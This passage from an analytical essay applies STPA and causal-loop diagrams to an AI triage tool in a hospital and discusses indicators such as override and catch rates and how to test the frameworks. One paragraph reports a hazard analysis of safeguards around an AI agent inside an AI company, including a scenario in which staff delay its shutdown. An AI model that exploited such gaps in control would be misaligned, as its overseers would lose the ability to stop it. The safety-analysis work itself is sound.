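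The two schools give different advice about adding a second reviewer. The high-reliability school treats the second reviewer as a backup, while Sagan's findings suggest that the first reviewer may become less careful, or that both may depend on the same faulty record, as apparently happened with the repeated reviews of the Minab site. A hospital can check which view is closer to the truth by measuring how often its two reviewers miss the same problem.

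### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a matter of keeping control over a process. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They next draw a diagram of who controls what, and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, they then ask whether it could be unsafe because it is missing, wrong, badly timed, stopped too soon, or continued too long. Finally, they work out why each of these failures might happen.

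The last step can uncover accidents in which every part works as its designers intended. A controller may act on an outdated picture of the process, or may face pressure that the designers never considered. Mylius applied the method to safeguards around an AI agent inside an AI company. In one of the resulting scenarios, staff delayed a shutdown because of commercial pressure. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found this scenario.

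Evidence that the method prevents accidents is limited. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if Google had done the analysis earlier. The result is encouraging, but the judgement was made in hindsight, and no second team tried a simpler method on the same system. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI, found surprisingly little empirical work on analysing AI hazards across a whole system. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, compared ten techniques and recommended using several together. They endorsed STPA less strongly than causal mapping, which diagrams causes and consequences, and warned that none of the techniques would be enough for catastrophic risks.

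### A triage tool, step by step

Suppose an emergency department buys a tool that reads a nurse's notes and a patient's vital signs, then recommends how urgently a doctor should see the patient. The nurse makes the decision. The loss to avoid is a patient dying or suffering lasting harm while waiting, and the hazard is a seriously ill patient in the low-urgency queue. STPA's four questions about the nurse's decision lead to four different problems:

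| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | Nobody reassesses a patient who gets worse in the waiting room |
| It is wrong | The nurse accepts a low-urgency recommendation for a patient with sepsis |
| It is badly timed | The nurse waits for the tool before calling a doctor to an obvious emergency |
| It stops too soon | Staff stop observing a patient after one reassuring score |

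The department can draw causal loops to see how these problems might develop over months. A plus sign between two quantities means they move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs (or none) and balancing if it has an odd number.

| Loop | Links | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Reliance → (−) checking → (+) errors caught → (−) apparent reliability → (+) reliance | Reinforcing |
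| Skill | Reliance → (−) unaided practice → (+) skill → (−) reliance | Reinforcing |
| Time | Reliance → (−) minutes per patient → (−) patients per nurse → (+) time pressure → (+) reliance | Reinforcing |
| Retraining | Urgency score → (+) tests ordered → (+) illnesses recorded → (+) next version's urgency score | Reinforcing |
| Harm | Reliance → (−) checking → (−) errors reaching patients → (+) reported harm → (−) reliance | Balancing |

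Earlier sections described how the checking and skill loops work. In the time loop, managers respond to faster decisions by giving each nurse more patients, so nurses have less time to disagree with the tool. In the retraining loop, patients with low scores get fewer tests, so doctors record fewer of their illnesses, and the next version of the tool learns from those records to rate similar patients as healthy.

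Only the harm loop counteracts the others, and it is probably the slowest. A patient sent to the wrong queue may collapse on a ward a day later, where nobody connects the collapse with the triage decision. The department could strengthen this loop by telling triage nurses what happened to their patients.

Barkett and colleagues also recommend a "pre-mortem" before launch, in which staff write down a plausible chain of decisions leading to a failure. This would help the department find links missing from its diagram. It would also force managers to state in advance how much time per patient they consider too little.

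### What the hospital should watch

Each loop suggests something to measure, but every measure can mislead.

| Indicator | What it may reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted errors | Nurses have stopped checking | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and nurses may be more alert if they suspect a test |
| Time per patient | Managers have used the time saved for more patients | Nurses may be faster because the patients are simpler, and a screen left open looks like careful reading |
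| Override rate | Nurses no longer disagree with the tool | The rate also falls when the tool improves |
| Unaided performance | Nurses are losing skill | A nurse can be good at triage and still miss the tool's errors |
| Low-urgency patients who soon need intensive care | Errors are reaching patients | The numbers are small and late, and some patients worsen unpredictably |

The override rate is easy to collect and easy to misread. Suppose the department sees 10,000 patients a month. The tool is wrong about 400 of them, and nurses correct 75% of those errors. They also wrongly override 1% of the tool's correct recommendations. A year later the override rate has fallen from about 4% to 2.5%, for which there are at least two possible reasons:

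| | At the start | The tool improved | Nurses check less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Errors caught | 300 | 150 | 152 |
| Wrong overrides | 96 | 98 | 96 |
| Total overrides | 396 | 248 | 248 |
| Errors left | 100 | 50 | 248 |

The override rate is the same in the last two columns, but nurses who check less leave almost five times as many errors. Planting errors would reveal the difference, because the nurses who check less would catch only 38% of them, while the others would still catch 75%.

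About 50 planted errors would be enough to detect a drop that large. To detect a fall from 75% to 65% reliably, the hospital would need roughly 325 in each period it compares. It should not plant them in the live queue, where a false low score could delay treatment for a dangerously ill patient. It could use past patients' records in a separate session, but nurses would then know they were being tested. Their results would probably show how well they can catch errors, but overstate how often they do on a busy night.

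Managers should also avoid turning the indicators into targets. A minimum of four minutes per patient would encourage nurses to leave the screen open for four minutes. A target for overrides would be worse, because nurses could meet it by rejecting good advice.

### Prediction or redescription?

The triage diagram has loops that raise reliance on the tool and one that lowers it, so it can explain either a rise or a fall in reliance afterwards. Kilian's framework and Pilditch's network of factors can too. To make a prediction, the hospital has to specify a number and a date in advance. For example, it might predict that the catch rate will fall by at least 10 points within a year while the tool's error rate stays the same. If the catch rate holds steady, the checking loop is weak or absent in that department. A hospital group could introduce the tool to its departments in random order, which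 would help to separate the tool's effects from those of a bad winter or a staff shortage.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their work on drift has a similar weakness, because the full evidence exists only after the failure. They also suggest a partial test for AI developers' safety policies: a change looks like learning if it follows new safety information, and like drift if it follows a competitor's moves. A hospital could apply the same test to cuts in its triage times by checking whether they followed a good audit or a budget shortfall, though a well-run hospital might have both in the same month.

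Kilian's paper does contain one relevant warning, that intelligence analysts might defer to AI output they could not inspect and mistake speed and scale for accuracy. The false report about the Chinese ship in spring 2026 looks very much like this. At Minab, however, commanders reportedly did the opposite. A broad warning with no date or frequency will usually match something, so one match is weak support for the framework.

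Pilditch took a bigger risk of being wrong by stating a premise that evidence could overturn, and evidence overturned part of it in less than three years. The more important claim, that the loops make harm accelerate, is still untested. If organisations adopted accurate tools widely for several years and their uncorrected errors grew no faster than their use of the tools, that would count against the claim.

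STPA's advocates make the more modest claim that it helps people find hazards they would otherwise miss. Two teams could test this by analysing the same tool, one with STPA and the other with an ordinary checklist, and comparing their lists of hazards with the incidents of the next two years. If STPA found no more of the hazards that led to incidents, the extra effort it takes would be hard to justify.

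On risks inside a single organisation, the structural-risk literature adds little to older research. Bainbridge described the loss of skill in 1983, and Rasmussen had described the pressure of cost and workload by 1997. Kilian and Pilditch pay more attention to what happens between organisations, such as rivalry and shared advice, which a hospital could miss if it analysed only its own operations. But the most exact results on those subjects came from economics and computer science, including Kleinberg and Raghavan's work on shared algorithms. So far, the structural-risk writers have mainly brought these concerns into AI policy, where most of the discussion was about faulty systems and malicious users.

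The forecasting results could make prediction easier. Before buying the triage tool, a hospital could ask both human and AI forecasters to predict the catch rate in a year if nurses have five minutes per patient, and if they have three. The hospital will see the result only for the time it chooses, so it can score only one forecast. After checking that three minutes is safe enough to try, a group with twenty emergency departments could randomly assign each department one of the two times and score both forecasts.
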